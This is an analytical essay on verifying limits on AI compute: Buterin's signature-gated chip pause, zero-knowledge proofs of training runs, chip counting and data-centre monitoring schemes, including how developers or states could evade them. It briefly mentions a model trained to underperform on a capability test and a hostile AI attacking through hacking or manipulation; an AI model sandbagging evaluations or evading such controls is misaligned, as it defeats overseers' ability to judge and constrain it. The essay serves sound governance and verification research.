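Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After a two-year pause, the remaining compute could do four times as much, so a 90 per cent cut would leave the equivalent of 40 per cent of the original supply, and a 99 per cent cut would leave only 4 per cent. Researchers would probably also improve their algorithms more slowly with so little compute for experiments.

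The pause would take years to prepare, because the chips already in data centres don't contain the control. Suppose the world's compute doubles every year and all new industrial hardware has the control from a certain date. Older chips would still provide half of all compute after one year, a tenth after about 3.3 years and a hundredth after about 6.6 years. Faster growth would shorten these times. Buterin was writing for a world in which strong AI might be five years away. To reduce the older chips' share to a tenth by then, governments would have had less than two years to agree on a design and start production.

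### Exemptions, home computers and control

The common signature rules out exemptions only if every industrial chip contains the control. Buterin suggests random inspections to confirm this. If 1 chip in 100 lacked the control and inspectors tested 300 chips at random, their chance of finding at least one such chip would be:

P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes the inspectors can choose from all the chips. They could not pick a chip that an army kept in a secret building, so inspections would work best at the factories.

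Buterin's proposal exempts home computers. Because he doesn't aim for a 100 per cent cut, nobody would need to put a kill switch in laptops or coerce small countries that refused to take part. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumers. This is a weak safeguard, since most laptops and phones are online all day and could fetch the signatures without their owners noticing. A legal definition of industrial hardware would protect people better, but someone would have to update it as consumer chips improved, and companies would lobby over it as they do over compute thresholds.

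Sharing control among three bodies protects well against someone who wants to keep AI running, because even if they took over two of the bodies, the third could still refuse to sign. This makes the non-military body important, since it could stop the other two if they answered to armies that wanted to race ahead. But each body could also stop everybody's hardware by itself, so anyone who wanted to shut AI down, or to demand something in return for a signature, would need to capture only one.

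A country that blackmailed others this way would stop its own data centres too, so it would lose a lot if it had many. It would lose much less if it had few, or if it had secretly stockpiled chips without the control.

### The odds of an accidental halt

The bodies could also stop the hardware by mistake. A cyberattack, a budget dispute or a lawsuit might prevent one of them from signing, and a chip can't tell an accident from a refusal. Suppose each body fails to sign in 0.5 per cent of weeks, or about once every four years, and that the failures are independent. The hardware runs for a whole year only if all three bodies sign in all 52 weeks, which takes 156 signatures. The chance of at least one accidental halt is:

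P = 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.54

Three fairly reliable bodies would therefore be more likely than not to halt the world's AI hardware by accident within a year. Reducing that risk to 1 per cent would require each body to miss no more than about one weekly signature in 300 years. Buterin thinks the ability to pause would itself do developers little harm, but this is true only if accidental halts are rare.

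If two signatures were enough, the hardware would stop only when at least two bodies failed in the same week. The chance of this in any one week is:

q = 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.000075

The first term covers the three ways exactly two bodies can fail, and the last covers a failure of all three. Over a year, the risk of an accidental halt is only about 0.4 per cent. But one body could no longer order a pause on its own, and two bodies with military ties could ignore the one without them.

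A grace period is probably a better compromise. If the hardware stopped only after two missed weeks in a row, the risk would be about 1.1 per cent a year. Any one body could still order a pause, but the hardware might take two weeks to stop, which could be too long in an emergency.

| Rule | Chance of an accidental halt in a year | Bodies needed to order a pause | Longest wait before the hardware stops |
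|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 54% | One | One week |
| Two of the three must sign | 0.4% | Two | One week |
| All three must sign, but the hardware tolerates one missed week | 1.1% | One | Two weeks |

Real failures would not be independent. A war could keep several bodies from signing at once, and a lawsuit that blocks a signature this week will probably block it next week too, so a short grace period would be less useful than it appears in the table. Engineers could limit the damage by making unsigned hardware slow down instead of stopping. Slowing it to a tenth of its normal speed would still achieve Buterin's 90 per cent cut in computing power, and hospitals and companies could keep their most important services going.

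### Choosing and replacing the signers

Buterin does not name the three bodies or explain who would choose them. Making them international offers limited protection, because governments fund such bodies and appoint their leaders. If one government could pressure all three, requiring three signatures would protect no better than requiring one. Clipper's two escrow agencies had the same problem. A treaty might give one key to a body that the United States trusts, one to a body that China trusts and one to a body that other countries choose. The United States and China could then each expect to be able to stop a race they thought too dangerous, which might persuade them to join.

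The treaty would also have to deal with lost keys. If a body lost its key or ceased to exist, the hardware would stop for good unless somebody could authorise a replacement. Requiring all three bodies to approve a replacement would not work if one no longer existed. But if two bodies could replace the third, they could also replace one that had refused to sign. A waiting period would stop them from ending a pause this way only if it was longer than the pause, and then a lost key could stop the hardware for a year or more.

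### Objections to the plan

According to Coinlive, Buterin considers the plan less difficult than other ways of pausing, even without the military enforcement that one critic thought necessary. He reasons that governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began, and the hardware would carry them out. A country that wanted to defect would have to manufacture new hardware rather than secretly flip a few switches, and he said this would take months of preparation.

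This is a good answer for the first weeks of a crisis. But Buterin wants a pause of one or two years, so by his own estimate a country with its own chip factories could defect before it ended. Such a country could also prepare earlier while pretending to comply. The United States and China would both have to put the control into the chips their companies make and let the other side check. If a major power refused, the others would have to pressure it, perhaps with sanctions and in the end with force. The signatures therefore reduce the need for force during a pause but don't get countries to join.

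The plan also needs a trusted chip that its owner can't tamper with, but according to Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, secure hardware on the market did not offer sufficient guarantees.

The plan would also work for only a limited time, because Buterin himself estimates that laptops will catch up with supercomputers in about five years. For a laptop as powerful as one H100 to match 10,000 of them by then, the computation needed would have to fall by a factor of about 6.3 every year. If it fell by a factor of only four, the laptop would need about 6.6 years, so a fairly large error in the rate makes little difference. Once laptops caught up, a pause that spared home computers would no longer cover the dangerous models, and governments would be tempted to extend it to home computers. Buterin would instead use the time to prepare for a hostile AI, which he expects to attack by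 hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people.

### Slower building of data centres

Buterin had earlier preferred his own plan, the soft pause, to Sanders's call for a halt to data centre construction, but by late 2026 he also favoured slowing the growth of compute immediately. A construction halt needs no special chip and leaves existing data centres running. The soft pause lets companies keep building but can switch off most of what they have built.

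On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Frances (2026). Of these, 28 proposed bans or moratoriums on building. Sanders then called for a national moratorium. On 8 November Buterin posted that he disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement to restrict data centres. He called the delay short and useful, and said that science would hardly suffer. He argued that many things besides AI hold research back, so slowing AI by a year would slow research by much less than a year. He concluded that slower growth in compute looked "quite net good".

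Buterin made this case without "doomer arguments", so people who think superintelligence is a remote danger could accept it too. But if he is right that better algorithms would limit the delay to two years, slower building also gives the world only two more years.

Decentralists have less to fear from local votes than from a national ban, because each community decides only about its own land and a developer can build elsewhere. For the same reason, local votes are a poor way to limit AI development worldwide.

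### "Against SURA" and Plan C

Later that month Buterin criticized a plan to keep building AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had published a post called "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). SURA is his name for the view that companies and countries that take alignment (making AI act on human values) seriously should stop even if their rivals continue, and that employees who share this concern should quit. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a worldwide pause (Plan A) but thinks it probably won't happen. He wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, which he thinks SURA would ruin.

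In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) breaks Plan C into four steps. First, the companies that care about alignment widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then concentrate on making one AI safe, and they release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander thinks a really good version of this plan has at least a 90 per cent chance of working. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a 6-to-12-month lead.

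Buterin bases his objection to Plan C on Alexander's own earlier essay, "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons". In it, Alexander recommended logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for everybody. Buterin thinks Plan C goes against this ideal because it rests on the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get there first. He finds it kinder in tone than openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, but much the same in practice. He claims only medium confidence in all this.

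His practical argument is that several laboratories could follow Plan C at once. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects each to feel threatened if the others work faster or have weaker safeguards, even if all of them claim to be protecting the public. They would also have a reason to keep their work secret in order to stay ahead. He returned to the question of who benefits from powerful AI, which had come up in his debate with Verdon on a16z's podcast, and complained that the laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries.

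Plan C includes a pause, but a few companies would decide when it began and ended. A decentralist should prefer Buterin's plan, which would give that decision to three international bodies. Alexander's best reply is that a worldwide pause probably won't happen, so someone has to prepare for the race to continue. Even thezvi, who rejects much of the post, considers this its strongest point. Buterin's objections show why Plan C is dangerous, but they don't make an international agreement more likely.

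### Splitting a model between countries

*Contra Scott on SURA* also discusses how Buterin would approach AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open-weight models. EconoTimes reports that he suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights (its parameters) between jurisdictions. This would make it harder for one organisation to control the complete set.

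One way to do this would be to split a large model, which processes text in a series of layers, between three countries. A data centre in the first country would run the first third of the layers and send its results to the second, which would run the next third and send its results to the third. Signals would travel around the whole loop for every token the model wrote. If the sites were 6,000 kilometres apart, each leg would take about 30 milliseconds in optical fibre and the loop about 90, so the model could write at most 11 tokens a second for any one user. This would be slow for a commercial product, but fast enough for researchers to study a dangerous model or give it carefully chosen work.

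Any of the three countries could stop the model by unplugging its own part, without a trusted chip or a weekly signature, and everyone else's computers would keep running. But this would not stop any other dangerous model, including one that a rival was training in secret, so the sandbox could not replace a limit on compute.

The countries would also have to split the model before its training finished. A company that trained the whole model in its own data centre would have had all the weights and could not prove that it had deleted every copy. The three countries could avoid this by training the model together, with each keeping its own layers from the start. People in other countries would still need those three governments' permission to use it.

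## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a developer show that a declared run stayed under a compute limit while keeping the model, the data and the method secret. A decentralist has less to fear from this than from Buterin's weekly signatures, because a hostile verifier who rejects a proof still can't stop a computer. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed. As late as October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described proving every step of a large language model's training as impractical with current techniques.

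### From the first commitment to the published claim

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be within a legal limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Before training, the developer would publish cryptographic commitments to the model's starting weights, the training text and a full description of the procedure. It would also publish the claim it intends to prove, that the run will use no more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

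Training then proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, and the software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. If a batch contains 10 million tokens, the run takes a million steps, and each step uses:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The proof has to show that every step started from the weights the previous step produced, used the committed text and followed the committed procedure. It also keeps a running total, where F(t) is the compute used after t steps:

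F(t) = F(t − 1) + 6 × 10¹⁸

The proof is valid only if the total never passes 10²⁵, and here it ends at 6 × 10²⁴. Anyone can check the proof, while the weights, the text and the procedure stay private.

### Why early proofs cost so much

A proof system translates a calculation into a very large set of equations, and working through them takes far more computation than the calculation itself. Researchers therefore began with small models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarises an early system that handled logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *zkDL* (2023) applied proofs to neural networks and took under a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million parameters.

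*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proved the training of a version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. This version had 10 million parameters and trained on 16 images at a time. Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each step, but it combined the proofs of all the steps into one 1.63-megabyte file, which a verifier could check in 130 milliseconds however long the training had lasted.

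Kaizen's proofs take little computation to check but a great deal to produce. Proving one training step of VGG-11 took 15 minutes, and at that rate a million steps would take more than 28 years. A language model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times as large. If proving time grew only in proportion to size, each step would take about 104 days and the whole run about 285,000 years on the same hardware.

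Some researchers have reduced the computation needed by proving something other than how the model was trained. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that a finished model is close to the best one for its data. In a method from Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses test questions, and the developer then proves the model's score. The developer can't train the model on those questions because it has already committed to the model. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but covered only the main operations.

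A score doesn't show how much compute went into a model, so a proof of this type can't verify a compute limit. It would suit a limit on what models can do, such as a ban on models with too much knowledge of biological weapons. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the test.

### A design built on spot checks

In June 2026 three researchers in Paris, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs of training had needed so much computation because of how earlier systems worked, not because of zero-knowledge proofs themselves. Earlier proofs were monolithic, meaning they put a whole pass through the model inside the proof. The researchers cite a 2025 estimate that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. At that rate, 10,000 chips that trained a model in 17 days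 would need about 23,000 years to prove the run.

Earlier systems also proved a slightly different calculation than the chips had performed. AI chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. If a chip kept only three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. Proof systems use exact arithmetic, so their results don't match the chip's to the last digit and can't confirm exactly what the chip did.

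The new design runs the training on ordinary chips and uses proofs only to check randomly chosen pieces of it. The developer first writes a specification that lists every operation, the order of additions and the random seeds, then publishes one fingerprint that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. It uses a Merkle tree for the dataset and the weights, which fingerprints every item and then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The developer needs only about 30 fingerprints to show later that one of a billion items belongs to the tree.

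Next, an auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification, which links the specification to a computation on real chips.

During the run, the software publishes roots for six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. It links the roots in a chain, so nobody can change an old one unnoticed. A developer could still invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor attaches a network tap to the cables between the servers to fingerprint the traffic independently.

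After the auditor signs the end of the chain, it reveals a random number it committed to before training. The number determines which steps and results the developer must prove. The developer reloads the weights for those steps, repeats the calculations on its chips and gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that it ran a program correctly. The program checks that the results match the published roots and the tap's record. It then recalculates a random selection of entries with the same rounding as the chip, and updates the FLOP total. The proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can check it in milliseconds.

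The specification stays private as well. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) had pointed out that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. In the June design, each developer privately feeds its own specification into the same public checking program. Outsiders can still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

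### The odds of catching a false declaration

Spot checks are cheap because they leave most of the run unchecked, so the guarantee is statistical. If a share f of the entries is wrong and the auditor samples k of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong entry is:

P = (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 samples miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor also has to pick a false step to check. If 1 per cent of steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000, it will miss them all about once in 23,000 attempts. But if a million-step run contains a single false step, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "detection-grade".

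This matters less for a compute limit, because a developer has to cheat a lot to gain much. Suppose it declares a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but secretly adds enough text to reach 10²⁵. About 40 per cent of the text it uses will then be missing from the committed dataset. Ten random checks would expose this with a probability of:

P = 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994

A model larger than the declared one would have weights that don't fit the committed tree, and the tap would detect any extra steps. The researchers estimate that checking compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run that cost $100 million.

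It would cost more to check that the developer followed the whole specification. For a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mixture:

| What the developer proves | Cost of each proof | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
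| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A complete training step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about a third of 1 per cent of the training budget, but the mixture includes only ten complete steps. The researchers estimate that guarding against a developer who might cheat anywhere in the procedure would take 500 to 1,000 random challenges and cost $7 million to $14 million. The upper figure is 14 per cent of the training budget, more than the overhead they claim for the whole scheme.

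### Measurements and estimates

The researchers put that overhead at 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of training. Most of it comes from forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. On eight H100 chips training a model with 7 billion parameters, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. They extrapolated the figure for a model more than 50 times as large, trained on thousands of chips.

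Large runs also split single calculations between chips. In the researchers' tests, forcing a fixed order on these calculations cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers expect the chips to do other work during most of the delay, but have not confirmed this in a full training run.

The figures for how much computing the proofs would need are all estimates. They depend on an assumed speed for the virtual machine and a guess that each multiplication and addition will need about 90 equations, though the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The researchers have not built the complete system. They write that nobody has yet proved backpropagation (the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights) for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic; Kaizen proved it for a much smaller network with simpler arithmetic. The researchers call proving it at full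 scale the riskiest of thirteen open problems and acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible. They still expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or around mid-2029.

Storage could be another problem. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes. The cost estimate covers copies from only the latest 100 steps, but an auditor who waits until the run ends may ask about any step. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps of a long run would take 81 petabytes. The alternative is to save occasional copies and recalculate the steps between them exactly.

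Chips also make random errors that nobody notices. The researchers expect roughly 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of this size, and an auditor can't easily tell one from a small act of cheating. An honest developer might therefore fail a check, and somebody would have to decide whether to excuse the failure.

The design is also limited to dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its parameters for every token. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or runs spread across several data centres. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. The researchers think these could be added without starting again. But they acknowledge that the most capable models depend increasingly on mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning, so many leading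 developers couldn't yet use the scheme even if it worked as planned.

Other designers of verification systems are more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps and random samples, but its first choice is to examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are a "tentative plan B, if and when they mature". Isolated computers avoid most of the computation needed to produce proofs, but a developer has to put its secrets on them and trust that nobody can get them out.

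### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the run the developer declares. It can't rule out a second run in a hidden data centre, which a verifier would have to find by other means. It also can't rule out secret training at a declared data centre alongside its ordinary work, although *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check for that.

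Even a declared run could hide earlier training. A developer could secretly spend 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model and then commit to the result as the starting weights of a run that uses another 6 × 10²⁴. The proof would be valid even though the model had used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. To prevent this, the developer would have to generate the starting weights from a public random number by a published method. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this requirement for a later version.

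The proof reveals almost nothing, but the network tap handles the traffic between servers, which can include weights and training results. The researchers assume that nobody has tampered with the tap or secretly set it up to help the developer. A compromised tap could leak the model or help conceal a violation, so rival parties would need to inspect it together.

A model trained within a compute limit can still be unsafe. Deciding whether it is safe depends partly on human judgement, which a proof can't replace. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs can't in general cover calculations that depend on an outside source, such as a human judge or a physical experiment, but can if the source signs each answer. A developer could then prove that a panel of experts had approved its model without revealing what the panel saw, though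 the public would still have to trust the panel.

Someone must also choose the statement that developers have to prove. The June design can show that a run stayed under a FLOP limit, or that an automated filter flagged less than a certain share of the training text. A government could choose a filter that flagged criticism of the government, and developers could then prove that they had obeyed the censors without showing them any of the text. A decentralist should therefore want a law that fixes the statement and makes it hard to add others.

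Buterin reached a similar conclusion about digital identity in his June 2025 essay "Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?" Zero-knowledge proofs can let people show that they are over 18, or that they have only one account, without giving their names. He welcomed the added privacy but argued that other dangers remained. A government or an employer can still force someone to hand over the secret behind their identity, exposing everything they have done under that identity. A proof also doesn't help people whom the identity system excludes, such as stateless people without papers. He preferred many identity systems, with none dominant.

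Both dangers apply to training runs. A government could order a developer to hand over its model and data, and the commitments would let officials confirm that they had received the real ones. Developers could also face exclusion, because each type of AI chip rounds numbers differently and currently needs its own hand-built checking software. A developer with an unsupported chip couldn't prove that it had obeyed the limit. If the law treated a missing proof as a violation, whoever decided which chips to support could shut out developers who used other chips.

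### Recent advances against cryptography

A proof is only as reliable as the cryptography behind it. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies didn't identify the cryptography, and they saw no immediate and widespread threat to it.

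The NSA sounded more worried in a separate advisory, which called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat." It urged agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but said he couldn't give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

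Two days before the joint statement, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind two of the main post-quantum standards. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum method that beats earlier ones in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said in an announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) that the results had no practical effect on today's security. But they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make cryptography faster, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that the government has not confirmed whether its warning concerned only these papers.

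The joint statement therefore doesn't put any particular proof system in doubt, but some are more vulnerable to attack than others. Groth16, which produces very small proofs, relies on elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind them, letting an attacker forge a proof for a run that had exceeded the limit. Groth16 has another drawback for decentralists. Its public settings come from secret numbers that someone must destroy, and anyone who keeps a full set can forge proofs without breaking the mathematics.

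Some newer proof systems rely on structured lattices instead. They should resist quantum computers, but they depend on the structures that Anthropic now trusts less.

STARKs, the type of proof the June design uses, typically rely on hash functions, which produce the fingerprints in a Merkle tree. Chiesa and colleagues' result about signed answers also needs only hash functions. A STARK is the more cautious choice because it doesn't rely on elliptic curves or lattices. The network tap uses SHA-256, which cryptographers have studied for more than twenty years, but the design uses Poseidon for most other fingerprints. Poseidon takes less computation to prove, but it is much newer, so attackers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. The researchers say that another suitable hash function could replace it.

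An attacker could target the auditor's signature as well as the proof. The auditor signs the end of the chain before revealing which steps it will check. A developer who could forge that signature could rewrite the record afterwards and correct only the steps the auditor had chosen. The auditor could adopt a post-quantum signature through a software update, but Coin Insider reports that the cryptography that establishes trust in a device can be difficult or impossible to replace once the device is in use. This could affect the chips in Buterin's pause, which would have to recognise genuine signatures for as long as they ran. If someone learned to forge those signatures, a data centre could keep running through a pause until its owner replaced the chips.

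## Detecting training that nobody has declared

Zero-knowledge proofs cover only the training runs that developers declare. Chips or training runs that the verifier has not been told about are called undeclared compute, and a secret run would not need an enormous amount of it. If 5,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they would reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP after:

10²⁵ / (5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 58 days

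A verifier therefore needs to know how many chips exist and who owns them, and somebody has to visit the data centres to check that the records are right.

### Counting the chips

The number of chips that a secret project could be using is whatever remains after the verifier has accounted for all the others:

U = M − D − R

M is the number of chips factories have made, D is the number inspectors have confirmed in declared data centres, and R is the number owners can prove they have scrapped. M is the easiest to find out because few companies make advanced AI chips.

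*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that factories have produced 20.2 million chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours, although the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

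Enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by counting chips alone would require an extremely accurate count, because about 800 H100s could reach that limit in a year, and 800 is only 0.004 per cent of 20.2 million. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to enforce, because reaching it in a year would take about 79,000 chips. If the limit were lowered every year to keep up with better algorithms, it would become steadily harder to enforce by counting.

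Ownership records and location checks don't show what a chip is doing, so a verifier also needs a way to examine the work inside declared data centres.

### Recording the work at existing data centres

In 2026, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI), proposed a way to detect undeclared training. His draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, is meant for rival states. It assumes the worst case, in which the data centre's owner is a government that colludes with all its companies to break the agreement secretly, and the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the owner's secrets.

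Engineers would add the equipment to existing data centres, mostly using parts already on sale. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent of what the hardware it monitors costs, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install instead of years.

The owner would arrange its chips in groups that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. On each cable, an optical splitter copies the traffic to a network tap, which sends the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic. Nobody can reprogram the tap. The owner calculates the same fingerprints from its own copy to check that the tap sends nothing else. The owner also keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and records what it says the chips were doing at each moment.

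This works best for inference. A few hundred chips can run a model by themselves, and the verifier can identify the job from the text that goes in and out. Training is harder to monitor because the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data with one another. The verifier would have to treat a whole training cluster as one group or tap much faster cables, and engineers are still working out whether tapping those cables is practical. The design is therefore least developed for training, the activity that the limit would cover.

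The verifier could still detect undeclared training at a declared site, because the owner has to be able to explain nearly all the traffic that leaves its servers. It could also compare the chips' output with their capacity. In one day, 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the declared work accounted for 70 per cent of this, the owner would have to show that the remaining capacity was idle, because that capacity could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six months.

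### Re-running random samples

The verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random and sends its choice to a sealed room inside the data centre. The owner must supply the matching traffic, along with the model and settings used. Three small computer clusters in the room all receive this data, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the fingerprints, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the original. It then checks whether the agreement allowed the work. The clusters release a verdict only if they all agree, and a verdict of compliance may contain only the fingerprints that passed.

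Because AI chips round their results, the clusters have to do the arithmetic in its original order. This requires the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the owner divided the work between chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes constantly while a model is running, so the owner doesn't have to log much. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay for a model with 4 billion parameters, but his software is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

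The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Suppose 1 per cent of the work at a site with 200,000 chips breaks the rules. That is the work of 2,000 chips, which would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier making 300 random checks a day would miss all the violations on about one day in twenty, but the chance of missing them all for a whole week is less than one in a billion. This assumes that every check of a forbidden job exposes it, which nobody has tested on a complete system.

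A failed check would not prove that the owner had cheated, because faulty hardware or software can also produce a mismatch. The checks would deter nobody if the owner could blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, gradually revealing more information until they can tell an error from a deliberate breach. He leaves the details to others because they are partly political.

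### Computers that only one side trusts

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed how hard it is to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya doesn't expect a solution soon. He points out that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

His design therefore lets each side rely on its own computers. Both sides have to trust only simple parts that they can inspect together, such as enclosures, one-way optical links and the splitters that copy the traffic. A splitter can be two strands of glass fused together, with no processor in which to hide a program.

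Repeating a large calculation still takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may not be able to make. The verifier can use chips it doesn't trust if it gives them the inputs but not the owner's reported result. A much simpler device that the verifier trusts then compares the two results. The chips can't fake a match because they have no access to the reported result.

Sensitive data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The owner relays every outgoing message through its own equipment to remove any information hidden in the light signal or its timing. The verifier gets a copy of the relayed message and can check that the owner hasn't changed it. Researchers in nuclear arms control set a precedent with CIVET, a system built to analyse radiation readings from warheads and tell inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

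The claim that the design needs no mutually trusted chips is fair, but both sides still have to trust guards, joint inspections and the security of their own factories. Cankaya would have each party distrust any processor not made in its own country. The United States and China could make their own, at least for simple devices. A country with no chip industry or a human rights organisation could not, so it would have to rely on someone else's judgment about which processors to trust.

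### A jointly verified data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), reached similar conclusions a year earlier. It also starts from pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that agreements may have to cover secret military work.

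They judged several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately or after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Immediately | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

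A limit on training belongs in the second row. The favourable forecast depends on governments paying for the work and wanting it to succeed. The Oxford researchers say most AI computation will remain unverifiable without political will.

Harack and colleagues prefer to put new verification hardware outside the AI chip. Equipment with one narrow purpose, such as fingerprinting network traffic, can use older manufacturing methods, so rival states could make it together or test it thoroughly. They think engineers might design, build and deploy it after as little as several months of concentrated work. This would avoid the long wait for new chips that Buterin's pause requires.

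The Oxford researchers also describe a quicker option that uses security features already built into chips such as the H100. These features can attest to the code a chip is running while keeping the data private. Cankaya avoids relying on them because he doubts that rival states would trust the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods together, so that if one fails, the other still works.

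Cankaya prefers to examine the evidence in a sealed room in each data centre, whereas the Oxford researchers would send encrypted data to a separate data centre in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect and monitor that centre, and normally nothing could enter or leave without their agreement. Having several such centres in different countries would prevent any one host from threatening to shut down the whole system. A few shared sites would be easier to guard than a room in every data centre, but they would hold many owners' secrets at once. Harack and colleagues say that construction could begin immediately, but they acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

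People could settle cases that software can't. In the Oxford proposal, a human assessor would examine the data inside the neutral centre and report only yes or no. Because the assessor would remember the data, they might then have to accept a ban of several years on working for a government or a leading AI company. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years.

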